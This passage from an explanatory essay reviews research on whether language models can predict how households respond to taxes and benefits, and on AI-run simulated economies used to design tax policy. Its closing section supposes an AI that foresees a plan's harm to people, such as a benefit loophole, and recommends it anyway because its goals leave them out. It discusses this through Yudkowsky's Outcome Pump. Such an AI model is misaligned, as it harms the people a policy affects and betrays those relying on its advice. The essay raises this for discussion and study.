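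The best-known test is *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, published in *Nature* in July 2026. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. The original researchers had all registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the successful results.

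In a typical survey experiment, researchers show a message to a random half of the participants and then ask everyone the same question. If the average rating of a carbon tax is 54 out of 100 among people who read an argument for it and 50 among the others, the treatment effect is 4 points.

To predict such an effect, the team gave GPT-4 the study's materials and answer scales and the profile of a fictional participant. The profile listed age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political outlook, according to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, an article in the German newspaper taz. GPT-4 then answered as that person would. The team repeated this for many profiles with and without the message, and the difference between the two averages was the predicted effect.

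The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of 476 effects and 105,165 participants. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predicted effects rose exactly in line with the real ones.

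The correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted online by the time GPT-4's training data ended, so memory doesn't explain this result. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and current models may do better.

GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of effects. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out that it predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. A model can rank every policy correctly and still do no better on size than the no-change baseline. Suppose three messages move opinion by 1, 2 and 6 points, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 12. Its predictions correlate perfectly with the real effects, but its errors add up to 9 points, the same total as predicting no effect for all three.

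If the forecasts are too large by a consistent factor, an examiner can easily correct them, for example by halving them. But someone first has to find the right factor by comparing earlier forecasts with real results, and a factor that works for messages about climate or vaccines may be wrong for a cut in benefits. The human forecasts were also too large, according to taz. Bickley reports that combining GPT-4's predictions with human ones was more accurate than using either alone. He also notes that GPT-4 was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican participants, which could matter for a benefit whose claimants differ from the general population.

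All 70 experiments measured answers to survey questions. A participant loses nothing by ticking a different box after reading a message, whereas the shop assistant who quits gives up 200 a month.

### Moving out of the survey

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many interventions at once. According to taz, these included field experiments, where researchers observe people in ordinary life. GPT-4's predictions correlated less strongly with the results than they had for the surveys, but about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts did. So the megastudies were harder for experts too, and the lower correlations don't indicate a weakness specific to LLMs.

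Chen, Hu and Lu (2024) focused on field experiments. They began with 15 papers from business journals and compared two ways of asking a model about them. In "observer" mode the model predicted a study's main conclusion directly, and in "participant" mode it simulated the participants' responses. The results matched the real ones in some settings but not others.

They then automated the process for *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025). *Simulating Public Opinion*, which reviews this research, reports that GPT-4 chose the right outcome about 78 per cent of the time across 319 published field experiments. *The AI interviewer* gives the same accuracy but a total of 276 experiments.

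*Simulating Public Opinion* reports worse results for studies on gender and studies outside Western countries, and *The AI interviewer* reports worse results on complex social issues. Many redistribution policies fall into at least one of these categories. For example, the Kenyan cash transfers took place outside the West, and their largest known benefit went to pregnant women and newborn babies.

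The 78 per cent figure should also be compared with a baseline. On EconCausal, a model that nearly always answered "raised" would score about 57 per cent. Because Chen and colleagues used published experiments, some of the results may have been in GPT-4's training data. A model can also choose the right outcome without being able to predict its size.

An adviser also needs to know who responds to a policy. *The AI interviewer* describes how Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. GPT-4 reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. The American wage top-up seems to have had this kind of interaction, affecting single and married mothers differently. A model that predicted only the average effect might miss the effect on married mothers.

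### HouseholdBench

*HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test with real household data and one of the newest. It combines six American surveys containing 21.7 million observations. Two measure people's economic expectations. The others record what households buy, whether people have jobs, how the same families' incomes change over decades, and where people live.

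The team wrote 32 prediction tasks and gave them to 13 LLMs, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. In each task, a model reads about a household's members, its recent history and the state of the economy, then predicts the household's next answer. The answer may be a number such as total spending, a category such as employed or unemployed, or a set of probabilities.

In 14 of the tasks, the model also reads about a change that the household did not cause. Some of these changes are real policies, such as the American tax rebates of 2001 and the stimulus payments of 2008. Others are job losses or hypothetical changes that an interviewer asked about. Huang and colleagues call all 14 "policy-response tasks".

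For numbers, they divide a model's total error by the total error of the no-change baseline:

$$\text{RelMAE} = \frac{\sum_i |\text{prediction}_i - \text{actual}_i|}{\sum_i |\text{last value}_i - \text{actual}_i|}$$

Suppose three households receive a rebate, and a model forecasts how much each will spend in the next quarter.

| Household | Last quarter | Next quarter | Model's forecast | No-change error | Model's error |
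|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 9,400 | 9,100 | 400 | 300 |
| B | 12,000 | 11,500 | 11,900 | 500 | 400 |
| C | 7,000 | 7,100 | 7,260 | 100 | 160 |
| Total | | | | 1,000 | 860 |

The ratio is 860/1,000, or 0.86, so the model's error is 14 per cent smaller than the error from using the household's last figure as the prediction. A ratio above 1 would mean that the model predicted less accurately than that figure.

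Fable 5.1 did about as well as this invented model. It cut the error by 13.6 per cent on the policy-response tasks and by 12.2 per cent across all the numerical tasks. Huang and colleagues also trained a separate XGBoost model on each task. XGBoost is a statistical method that combines many small decision trees.

| Forecaster | Error ratio, ordinary tasks | Error ratio, policy-response tasks |
|---|---|---|
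| XGBoost, trained on each task | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| No-change baseline | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.14 | 1.43 |

XGBoost also came first overall, with an average rank of 3.4 across the tasks, and Fable 5.1 was close behind at 3.8. But on the policy-response tasks, XGBoost had been trained on data from other households facing the same kind of change, such as people who received the same rebate. No government would have that data for a new policy. Fable 5.1 had no such training but achieved about two-thirds of XGBoost's improvement.

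Even XGBoost removed only about a fifth of the error. A household's spending depends on events that nobody could predict from a survey, such as a broken boiler, so the best possible forecaster would also leave much of the error.

A model can sometimes beat the no-change baseline without understanding the policy. Suppose household B bought a car last quarter. Its spending will probably fall next quarter with or without a rebate, and a model that predicts this drop will beat the baseline even if it can't predict how people use rebates. Some of the tasks therefore test two skills at once, predicting what a household would have done anyway and predicting the treatment effect, which is how the household responds to the policy change.

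Huang and colleagues found no large drop in accuracy on data released after February 2026, which most of the models could not have been trained on. The models are therefore unlikely to have memorised individual households. They could still have memorised the average responses to the 2001 and 2008 payments, because economists published well-known estimates of these long ago.

### Learning ordinary behaviour and predicting a response

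The team then trained two open models on about 100,000 examples from the ordinary tasks, leaving out the policy-response tasks. The smaller one, Qwen3.5-4B, improved greatly. When the team averaged 16 of its predictions, its error ratio on the ordinary tasks was 0.87, slightly better than Fable 5.1's.

Huang and colleagues report that the gains carried over to the policy-response tasks. The small model did improve there, with its ratio falling from 1.43 to 1.30 after training, and to 1.13 with 16 averaged predictions. But even at 1.13 it did worse than a forecast of no response. The larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, worsened from 1.04 to 1.18, or from 1.01 to 1.03 with averaging.

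This is roughly what we would expect from the Lucas critique. A model can learn from thousands of households how spending usually changes from one quarter to the next, but this helps little when a policy gives households a new reason to change their spending. Fable 5.1's better score on the policy-response tasks must come from something else it learned, perhaps from reading about how people handle money.

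The models also make systematic mistakes. In one task, they predicted whether unemployed people would still be unemployed the next month. Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra predicted that between 94 and 100 per cent would be, but only half were. In that task and a second one about unemployment benefits, they missed every person who stopped looking for work. In five of the nine tasks with categorical answers, GPT-6 Astra gave the most common answer for every person.

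The way the question is asked may cause part of this. If each of 100 people has a 52 per cent chance of staying unemployed, "unemployed" is the best single guess for each person. Adding up those guesses gives 100 unemployed people instead of the expected 52. A government that wants a total should ask for each person's probability and add those up.

Individuals are hard to predict. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a study in which digital twins, AI systems modelled on particular people, did not yet reproduce those people's views. A government can tolerate many individual errors if they cancel out in the total, but the job-finding errors don't, because nearly all of them are in the same direction.

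### What people would do with a raise

In one of the policy-response tasks, households imagine that their income permanently rises by 10 per cent and say what share of the extra money they would spend or donate. The median household said 5 per cent. Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra predicted 30 to 40 per cent.

A gap of this size would matter to a planner. If ten million people each get an extra 1,000 a month and spend 5 per cent of it, shops take in an extra 500 million a month. If they spend 35 per cent, shops take in 3.5 billion, which could lead them to hire staff or raise prices.

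The models were clearly wrong about how people would answer the survey. It is less clear whether they were wrong about how people would behave, because the survey answer is hard to believe as a description of what people would do over several years.

A household earns 50,000 dollars a year and spends 45,000. If it gets five successive permanent raises of 10 per cent and spends only 5 per cent of each raise, its income reaches about 80,500 dollars while its spending rises to only about 46,500, so it saves 42 per cent of its income. If most American households behaved like this, the country's saving rate would have climbed steeply as incomes grew over the past half-century, but it has mostly stayed below 15 per cent.

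Economic theory also predicts that households will spend nearly all of a raise they expect to last, because they can do so every year without running out of money. A model that simply repeated the theory would have predicted a share close to 100 per cent. The three models' predictions fell between that figure and the survey result.

Spending records from an actual payment are also closer to the models. Parker, Souleles and colleagues (2013), in *Consumer Spending and the Economic Stimulus Payments of 2008*, estimated that households spent 50 to 90 per cent of those payments within about three months. Other economists have since argued for lower figures. But the payments were temporary, and people should spend a smaller share of a temporary payment than of a permanent raise.

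The survey answers could still be honest. People may have been thinking of the first few months, when they would pay off a credit card before buying anything new. The median also doesn't reflect how much some households would spend. If 60 households say 5 per cent and 40 say 50 per cent, the median is 5 per cent but the average is 23 per cent, and total spending depends on the average.

The models' predictions were still wrong, because Huang and colleagues asked them to predict people's answers, and a good prediction would account for people often describing themselves as thriftier than they are. The models also predicted stronger responses than households reported on other policy-response tasks. GPT-4 did the same in the Nature study, where the researchers wanted to know the survey answer itself. So the models very likely do exaggerate responses in general, even if this example overstates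 how much.

An examiner could separate the two explanations by asking the AI what share people would say they'd spend and what share they would have spent a year later. The examiner would check the first answer against the survey and the second against spending records. If the AI answers 35 per cent both times, it isn't distinguishing between what people say and what they do.

### Realistic answers with the wrong effects

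People who use LLMs to simulate survey participants usually check whether the simulated answers look like real ones. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tests whether simulations that pass this check also estimate treatment effects correctly.

One test used a climate experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries that tried 11 ways of changing people's minds, such as telling them that scientists agree about climate change. Three small, older models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) received the real participants' profiles and predicted, on a scale of 0 to 100, how strongly each person believed in climate change, how far they supported climate policies, and how much they would do about it. To measure how much people would do, the organisers let the real participants do dull work on screen and planted trees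 in return.

The LLMs' simulated answers missed the real ones by 24.3 to 26.1 points on average, only slightly more than two simple regressions, which missed by 23.0 and 23.7. But the LLMs missed the treatment effects by 8.7 to 9.4 points, about twice as much as the regressions, which missed by 4.3 to 4.4. Unlike the LLMs, the regressions learn from real responses.

Suppose people's average belief is 60 without a message and 62 with it, so the message adds 2 points. One simulation predicts averages of 58 and 65. Both are close, but the simulated effect is 7 points instead of 2. Another simulation predicts 50 and 52. Both averages are 10 points too low, but the effect is exactly right.

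Choosing the simulation with the most realistic answers can make the forecasts worse. When Li and Ji gave the models examples of how similar people had answered, all three models gave more realistic answers. But the error in the predicted effects rose in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome, and for Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of action it rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Asking the models to reason from a person's values to their beliefs and then to their sense of obligation reduced the error in eight of the nine combinations, but the overall error, 5.4 to 5.8 points, was still larger than that of the regressions.

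A researcher who has real answers only from people who saw no message can't tell that this is happening. The same caution applies to training models on past experiments. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. This usefully brought the simulated answers closer to real ones in studies the models hadn't seen, but someone planning a policy would have to check the effects separately.

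The largest errors concerned action. In the real data, belief and action had a correlation of only 0.11, so how strongly someone believed in climate change barely predicted how much work they would do. In GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers the correlation was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 when the model reasoned from people's values. A message can strengthen someone's beliefs without making a dull task more pleasant. In the original experiment, which Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) describe in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, none of the messages got people to do more of the work and several led them to do less.

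Li and Ji also rewrote three of the messages to weaken or reverse their arguments. GPT-4o-mini generally adjusted its predictions for belief and policy support in the right direction, but its predictions for action followed no consistent pattern. Telling it that belief and action are only loosely connected improved its predictions for one message, made almost no difference for another and made them much worse for the third. The reasoning prompt's results are also hard to explain if the errors come only from tying action to belief too tightly, since that prompt tied them most tightly and yet gave the most accurate effects.

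The same mistake would be serious with the guaranteed income. A shop assistant may sincerely say that everyone who can work should, and then quit because her bus fare and childcare cost more than the 200 a month she gains from working. We can't tell from three models this small whether Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra would leave her costs out of its prediction, but their results show that an examiner has to test predictions of behaviour separately from predictions of opinion.

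### Who joins a Chinese pension scheme

*Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines a case closer to an actual social policy. In China, workers without a formal employer can choose whether to join a pension scheme. The employee scheme pays more, but these workers have to cover the whole contribution themselves. The resident scheme is cheaper and pays less. The study used data on 15,672 of these workers, 56 per cent of whom had joined one of the schemes.

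They trained an open model to predict each worker's choice from income, assets, family, local pension rules and contribution history. Their main measure, the F1 score, combines the share of predicted enrolments that are correct with the share of actual enrolments that the model predicted, and a perfect score is 1. Whether people join counts for 60 per cent of the final figure, and which scheme they choose counts for 40 per cent. The trained model scored 0.93 on workers who weren't in its training data, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.94 without special training.

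Predicting that everyone joins would already score about 0.72 on the first part, and the models were also given whether each worker had joined before, so those scores are less impressive than they look. One of the printed examples is a 44-year-old temporary worker who had paid into the resident scheme for 14 years without a break and needed 15 to qualify for a pension. Before training, the model predicted that she would not participate, and afterwards it correctly predicted that she would. She had an obvious incentive to pay for one more year, but assuming that people carry on as before would have given the same answer.

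A change in the rules would distinguish between these two explanations. Suppose the government raised the requirement from 15 years to 20. The woman would then be six years from a pension instead of one, and a forecaster who understood her incentive would at least think her less likely to pay. The study tests only whether a model can predict who is enrolled under existing rules, and Li and colleagues leave systematic tests of new rules to future work.

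The trained model also did worse on four other Chinese surveys, where its average score was 0.75. Those surveys were only one or two years older and covered the same pension system. Differences in the mix of workers and in the wording may explain part of the drop, but a new policy would usually change more than that.

The contents of the prompt can affect how accurately an LLM does this kind of work. With only the basic facts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 468 mistakes on 2,350 workers. It made 246 when the prompt also included local rules and ready-made figures, such as the minimum contribution as a share of what the household could afford. Reminders had a similar effect in the story tests.

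Newer models were also not reliably better. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.90 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.82, both below the older Opus 4.6. The prompt may have suited some models more than others, since the team developed it with an older Claude model. In HouseholdBench, too, GPT-6 Astra did slightly worse overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. A government shouldn't assume that the latest model will best predict its citizens' behavior.

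### Forecasting a new tax or benefit

Suppose the government asks an AI how many shop assistants will quit under the guaranteed income, and it answers 20 in 100. With a million shop assistants, that would cost 160 million a month. If the AI exaggerates as much as GPT-4 did in the survey experiments, the true figure is 10 in 100 and the cost is 80 million.

The direction of the error depends on the question, so halving every forecast would be a mistake. In HouseholdBench, the models that greatly overestimated how much of a raise people would spend also expected almost nobody to leave unemployment, and missed everyone who stopped looking for work. Quitting a job is a change of status, like leaving the labour force, so an AI that tends to predict the status quo might underestimate how many people quit.

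The government therefore needs a record of the AI's errors for each kind of outcome. It could ask the AI to forecast the results of past trials of cash payments and wage top-ups, using only trials whose results appeared after the AI was trained, and compare the forecasts with those results. If the AI predicts an average fall in employment of 8 percentage points and the trials found a fall of 4, the government could reasonably halve the AI's forecasts of changes in employment. It could check the AI's spending forecasts only against trials that also measured spending.

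Few trials will resemble a permanent guarantee with an 80 per cent effective tax rate, so the corrected forecast will still be uncertain. A range of 5 to 20 in 100 means a cost between 40 and 160 million a month. If the budget can't cover 160 million, the government could start with a lower guarantee or try the plan in one region.

There is less evidence on whether AI can predict how rich people respond to taxes. None of these tests asked a model how much income a surgeon would move into a company after a tax rise, and household surveys reach few people with incomes that high. The revenue-maximising top tax rate depends heavily on that response. An AI's success at predicting how ordinary families spend a rebate is weak evidence that it can predict what the surgeon would do.

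HouseholdBench and the pension study also predict each household's response separately, holding wages and prices at their current levels. If 20 in 100 shop assistants quit, shops may have to raise pay, which would bring some of the assistants back and push up prices for everybody else. To forecast these effects, a model has to predict how shop owners respond to the assistants quitting and how the assistants then respond to the higher pay.

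## Testing policies in simulated economies

Under the guaranteed income, winning back shop assistants who quit would be expensive, because an assistant keeps only 20 of every extra 100 she earns. For her to gain 250 a month from working instead of 200, a shop has to raise her pay from 1,000 to 1,250. The shop will probably pass some of that cost on to customers, and higher prices reduce what the guarantee can buy.

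Researchers can look for such equilibrium effects in a simulated economy. They write a program in which a planner sets taxes or benefits and artificial workers each have a goal and a set of possible actions. In each round, the workers act, the program calculates everyone's income, and the workers see the result before acting again. The simulated treatment effect is the difference in outcomes between a run with the policy and a run without it. Researchers can repeat this thousands of times, which no government can do with a real country. But the results apply to a real country only if the artificial workers behave enough like its people.

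### The AI Economist

The best-known early example is *The AI Economist* (2020), by Zheng, Trott and colleagues, most of whom worked at the software company Salesforce. It simulates four workers who gather wood and stone, trade them for coins, and build houses that earn more coins. Some workers earn more per house than others. The workers learn through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. A worker's reward rises with its coins, though each extra coin adds less than the last, and falls with the labour it does. Without being told to specialise, the less skilled workers learned to gather and sell materials, and the most skilled learned to buy them and build.

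The planner also learns, and it sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets at the start of each of ten tax years. The program shares the revenue equally among the workers. Like a real government, the planner can see what workers own and earn but not how skilled they are. Its score is equality multiplied by total income, where equality is 1 minus the Gini index. If equality is 0.5 and income is 1,000, the score is 500. A tax that raises equality to 0.6 but cuts income to 900 scores 540, so the planner would choose it.

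This two-level learning is unstable because the planner and the workers must each adapt to the other's changing behaviour. High taxes early in training can also stop workers from discovering how to earn anything. The team therefore trained the workers without taxes first, then gradually raised the maximum rate from 10 to 100 per cent while the planner learned.

The planner's final taxes scored 16 per cent higher than a schedule based on the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula, which extends the top-rate formula to all incomes. Equality was 47 per cent higher and total income 11 per cent lower than with no taxes.

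In a later paper with the same main title, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) showed that the planner's advantage over Saez's formula depended on the kind of economy. In a simpler economy, where 100 workers each choose their labour once and never trade, the formula gives the best taxes, and the planner learned almost the same ones. In the trading world, the planner beat the formula by 12 per cent with four workers and 8.6 per cent with ten.

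The formula leaves out an effect of trade. When the tax on incomes between 204 and 510 coins went up, the two least skilled workers earned less, although neither earned enough to pay it. The most skilled worker bought less wood and stone, so the others sold less and at lower prices. Jones raised a similar objection to the top-rate formula, that a tax on one person can reduce what others earn.

The team used an ordinary statistical analysis of the simulated tax records to estimate the elasticity of income at about 0.87, but Saez's formula produced the best results when they set it to about 3. In the top-rate formula, with $a = 1.5$, that change would lower the revenue-maximising rate from 43 to 18 per cent. The value of 3 comes from a game with four players, so it isn't evidence about the right rate for America. But the result shows that an economist could measure individual responses correctly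 and still choose the wrong tax.

### How the workers avoided tax

The high earners also learned to avoid tax by earning a lot in one year and little in the next. This worked because the planner had set lower rates on some high incomes than on middle ones. Suppose the tax is 50 per cent on the first 100 coins a year and 20 per cent on anything above that. A worker that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in total. If it earns 200 in one year and nothing in the other, it pays 50 plus 20, or 70. Zheng and colleagues did not see this behaviour under a version of the American schedule, where rates rise with income, so a worker with uneven earnings pays more tax.

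A surgeon with his own company can do something similar by choosing when it pays him. But he can also move abroad or hide income, and the simulated workers could do neither. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the planner's advantage depends on there being no responses outside the modelled actions, and on how the researchers define welfare. The planner learned to handle every form of avoidance in its simulation, which is easier than handling forms its designers hadn't thought of.

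In the 2020 study, Zheng and colleagues also tested the taxes on people, who were paid to play the game through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks. With human players, the planner's taxes balanced equality and income about as well as Saez's, so the 16 per cent advantage did not carry over. The planner's taxes did better than Saez's on another measure, which gives more weight to people with low incomes. Zheng and colleagues present these results as encouraging, since they had not adjusted the taxes for human players. The results also show that a gain among simulated workers can shrink or disappear among real ones.

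### LLM Economist

Simulated workers trained by trial and error pursue their reward more single-mindedly than people do. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) tries to make simulated workers behave more like people by having an LLM play each one.

The simulation starts by giving up to 100 workers a persona and a skill level drawn from a distribution that matches American census data on incomes. One worker is a 26-year-old retail clerk who lives paycheck to paycheck and wants low taxes for workers like herself. Another is an entrepreneur who feels that higher taxes punish success.

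The planner, also an LLM, first announces the tax rates. In each step, every worker receives information about its income, tax and past results, then chooses how many hours to work, from 0 to 100 a week. Its income is its skill multiplied by its hours, and the tax revenue is shared equally among the workers. After a tax year of 128 steps, the planner reviews the results and can change each rate by up to 20 percentage points. When the tax year was only 8 steps, the workers had no time to adjust and the planner reached 62 per cent of the best possible welfare, compared with 90 per cent at 128 steps.

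In one version, workers care only about income and effort. In the other, the LLM also judges whether the persona would be satisfied with the tax, and a dissatisfied worker loses part of its utility.

Karten and colleagues claim in their abstract that their LLM planner improves on Saez's taxes, but their detailed results show the opposite. In the version that includes personas' satisfaction, the planner's taxes raised welfare by 93 per cent over current American rates, while the Saez schedule raised it by 114 per cent. The Saez schedule also did better in the simpler version. The team found that schedule by searching for improvements near the planner's own solution, so the two results are not independent. So the LLM found good taxes for this simulation, and a further search found better ones.

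The 93 per cent is also hard to interpret because it measures utility, which has no natural zero. Adding the same amount to every worker's utility would change the percentage without changing how anyone responds to a given tax.

The team then let the workers elect the planner each year. Candidates wrote platforms, and one reasoned that cutting middle tax rates and offering a research rebate would win over founders, while teachers would accept a small rise in the top rate. In a run with three workers, two of them kept electing each other and held the third's utility about 25 per cent below their own. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare swung up or down depending on who won.

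This addition is useful because a planner can design a good benefit and still lose it to the people who control the programme. But any two of three voters can outvote the third, and LLMs are trained on a lot of text about majorities exploiting minorities. The run shows that the simulation can produce this behaviour, but not how often real voters would behave this way.

Karten and colleagues acknowledge that workers' skills never change, that the personas only roughly match how traits combine in real people, and that the main results come from a single small model, Llama-3.1-8B. In the story tests, that model was poor at predicting people's behaviour without a reminder. An appendix tests two other models, and GPT-4o reached 98 per cent of the best possible welfare, compared with 90 per cent for Llama. GPT-4o is therefore better at finding the optimum, but that doesn't mean it behaves more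 like a real retail clerk.

Two other features of the simulation matter more for redistribution. First, the program coaches its workers, for example by sending one a message that cutting its hours lowered its utility and that it should work more. A worker that follows this advice will look rational however well the LLM models human behavior. Second, income is skill times hours, so pay per hour never changes, and wages would not rise even if every clerk cut her hours. Workers affect one another only through the shared revenue and the elections, so the simulation leaves out wage and price effects, which are the main reason to simulate an economy.

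*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) does include changing wages and prices. It simulates 50 LLM households for 120 months, and its LLM planner scores higher on equality times productivity than Saez's formula, American tax rates or no tax. The economy without taxes is the least productive of the four, with unemployment above 10 per cent, whereas in the AI Economist it was always the most productive. The AI Economist measures productivity by income and *TaxAgent* by average wealth, but their results still conflict on whether redistribution reduces output.

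### Economic World Model

One way to choose between simulations is to fit them to real data. In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on the American Consumer Expenditure Survey for 2014 to 2018, so that simulated households would change their spending and working hours as real ones did. The rest of the economy follows standard equations for firms, banks and the government. The team adjusted these until the simulation roughly reproduced American output, consumption, debt and other totals for 2015 to 2019.

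The aggregate results look good. The simulated and real distributions of household spending in 2020 to 2024 overlapped by 94.9 per cent. When the team restarted the model each year from actual figures, its 2024 forecasts of output, consumption and capital were all within 0.8 per cent. This was a fairly easy test, because the American economy grew by nearly 3 per cent in both 2023 and 2024, and a forecaster who assumed that growth would repeat would have been at least as accurate about output. The model also missed the slump of 2020, though it correctly predicted the direction of the other changes once the team entered the fall in working hours.

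The model is much weaker at predicting how households change their behaviour. On a scale where 0 is perfect and predicting the average change for everyone scores 1, it scored 0.88 for spending and 0.94 for hours worked. It also underestimated how many households do no paid work, predicting 7.0 per cent when 24.1 per cent in the test data reported none. To forecast the effects of the guaranteed income, it would have to predict this share well.

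Mi and colleagues then gave the model to a planner, an LLM from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which proposes several policies, runs each through the model and picks one. They compared it with the same LLM choosing without the model. When the goal was to maximise GDP through tax policy, simulated GDP by 2025 was 8.89 per cent higher with the model, or 10.29 per cent higher when the simulation included a pandemic. For pension policy, the gains were 2.05 and 2.69 per cent.

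All of these gains were measured inside the model. No government adopted the taxes, and the same model helped choose the policies and scored them. Suppose three tax plans would each raise real GDP by 2 per cent, but the model scores them at 1, 2 and 5. The planner picks the third plan, and the reported gain is 5 per cent instead of 2. The more plans the planner tries, the more likely it is to find one that the model overrates.

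The tax gains also depended on how much more people work when taxes change, which is the model's weakest part. The planner generally chose lower and less progressive income taxes, and total hours were 13.29 per cent higher than under the unaided LLM, or 15.28 per cent higher with the pandemic. A 13 per cent rise adds more than five hours to a 40-hour week. If real people respond less than that, most of the extra GDP disappears. An unaided LLM that kept taxes higher because it predicted a smaller response would lose this comparison even if that prediction were correct for real people.

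When Mi and colleagues changed the planner's goal from GDP to social welfare, it set higher and more progressive taxes. Measured welfare rose by 34.40 per cent, while hours fell by 12.39 per cent and GDP by 11.11 per cent. The planner's support for redistribution therefore depended on the goal it was given. A government could use such a planner to see the trade-off between welfare and output, if the simulation's estimate of the fall in GDP were accurate.

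### When a simulation agrees with the textbook

Researchers often support a simulation by showing that it reproduces known economic results. In the AI Economist's economy without trade, the simulated workers maximise the kind of utility that Saez's formula assumes, so a match with the formula confirms that the program works but not that real people behave that way.

With LLMs, textbook assumptions can also enter the simulation through the training data. If the simulated entrepreneur works less after a tax rise, that may be because real entrepreneurs do, because economics textbooks predict it, or because his persona includes the belief that taxes feel like a punishment. The simulation looks the same in all three cases. Training workers on survey data, as Mi and colleagues did, avoids some of this problem, but their equations for firms and banks still come from economic theory.

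Two models can also make the same prediction for different reasons. Mi and colleagues simulated a government that borrows heavily early on, and compared the results with those of an older theoretical model. Both models predicted higher consumption, lower investment and a higher return on capital. But in the older model the return rose because the country had less capital, and output fell by 0.489 per cent. In the new model capital stayed the same and output rose by 0.098 per cent. They acknowledge that the comparison can't show which model is correct, because there are no observations of the United States borrowing in this way.

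Zheng and colleagues claim that their simulated workers answer the Lucas critique because they can adapt to a new tax. The workers do adapt, which statistical patterns from past data can't do, but only evidence about people can show whether they adapt as people would.

### Checking a simulation against a real reform

Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026) come closer to a real test in *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*. They had an LLM play ten residents of the United Arab Emirates during the Covid-19 pandemic and asked how likely each was to go to work, shop, use public transport and so on under the restrictions in force. They used a year of Google's mobility data to convert the answers into forecasts, then tested the forecasts on data from October 2021 onwards. The average error was 20.7 per cent smaller than a standard statistical method's.

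This advantage comes entirely from one of the six categories, workplaces, where the statistical method missed by 70 points and the simulation by fewer than 8. The simulation did worse in three of the others, and without workplaces its average error would have been about 18 per cent larger than the statistical method's. The team ran the test on only ten dates, and it lists a forecast of no change as a baseline but gives no score for it. The LLM's training data may also have included accounts of how the pandemic went. Before the conversion step, the simulation's average error was three times as large, and a government planning a new benefit would not have a year of data on that benefit to correct its simulation.

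A convincing test would use a reform whose results nobody knows yet. The researchers would publish the simulation's forecast and leave the program unchanged until the data came in. The forecast should cover wages, prices and the incomes of people who don't receive the benefit, since a simulation is meant to add information about these. The researchers should compare its accuracy with that of economists' forecasts, a forecast of no effect, and a forecast from the same artificial households with wages and prices held fixed. The last comparison would show whether simulating the market improves the forecast.

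A trial like the one in Kenya would suit a forecasting test, because it measured local prices and the effects on neighbours who received no money. A program that forecast such results would show knowledge it couldn't have copied from a textbook. None of the five teams reports a test of this kind. Of their experiments, only Zheng and colleagues' game with human players had real people respond to a planner's taxes.

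Without such a test, a simulation is more useful for finding loopholes than for forecasting totals, because anyone can check a loophole on paper. The guaranteed income has a loophole much like the one the AI Economist's workers found. If the government calculates the payment each month, a shop assistant who earns 1,000 a month loses 600 of the payment every month, or 7,200 a year. If the shop pays her whole year's wages in December, she loses only December's payment of 1,000 and is 6,200 better off. The government can close this loophole by calculating the payment on annual income, but the payment will then respond more slowly when somebody loses her job.

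## Checking whether the AI acts on what it knows

An AI that discovers the December loophole can close it, warn the government, or leave it in the plan. Its choice depends on its goals as well as its knowledge. If its goals leave out the people a plan will hurt, it may foresee the harm and recommend the plan anyway. Writers on AI safety have argued about this possibility for years, and since 2025 companies have tested something close to it by giving AI systems small businesses to run.

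### The genie that knows but doesn't care

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines an "Outcome Pump", a device that resets time until a chosen outcome occurs. Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you can't rescue her yourself because you are in a wheelchair. The device doesn't take instructions in English, so you hold up her photograph and set the device to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If you rule out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck.

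You could keep adding rules, but you also want her unhurt and not terrified, and you would prefer that the family dog survive. Yudkowsky argues that no short wish covers all of this, because you can't foresee which of your values the next strange plan will violate. He concludes that a genie is safe only if it judges outcomes by the same values you do.

Unlike the pump, which has no intelligence, an AI can know exactly what you want and still not care. Rob Bensinger, who has worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this point in 2013. He was answering the argument that people are safe either way, because an AI too dim to understand "be friendly" is too dim to be dangerous, while an AI that does understand will do as it is told.

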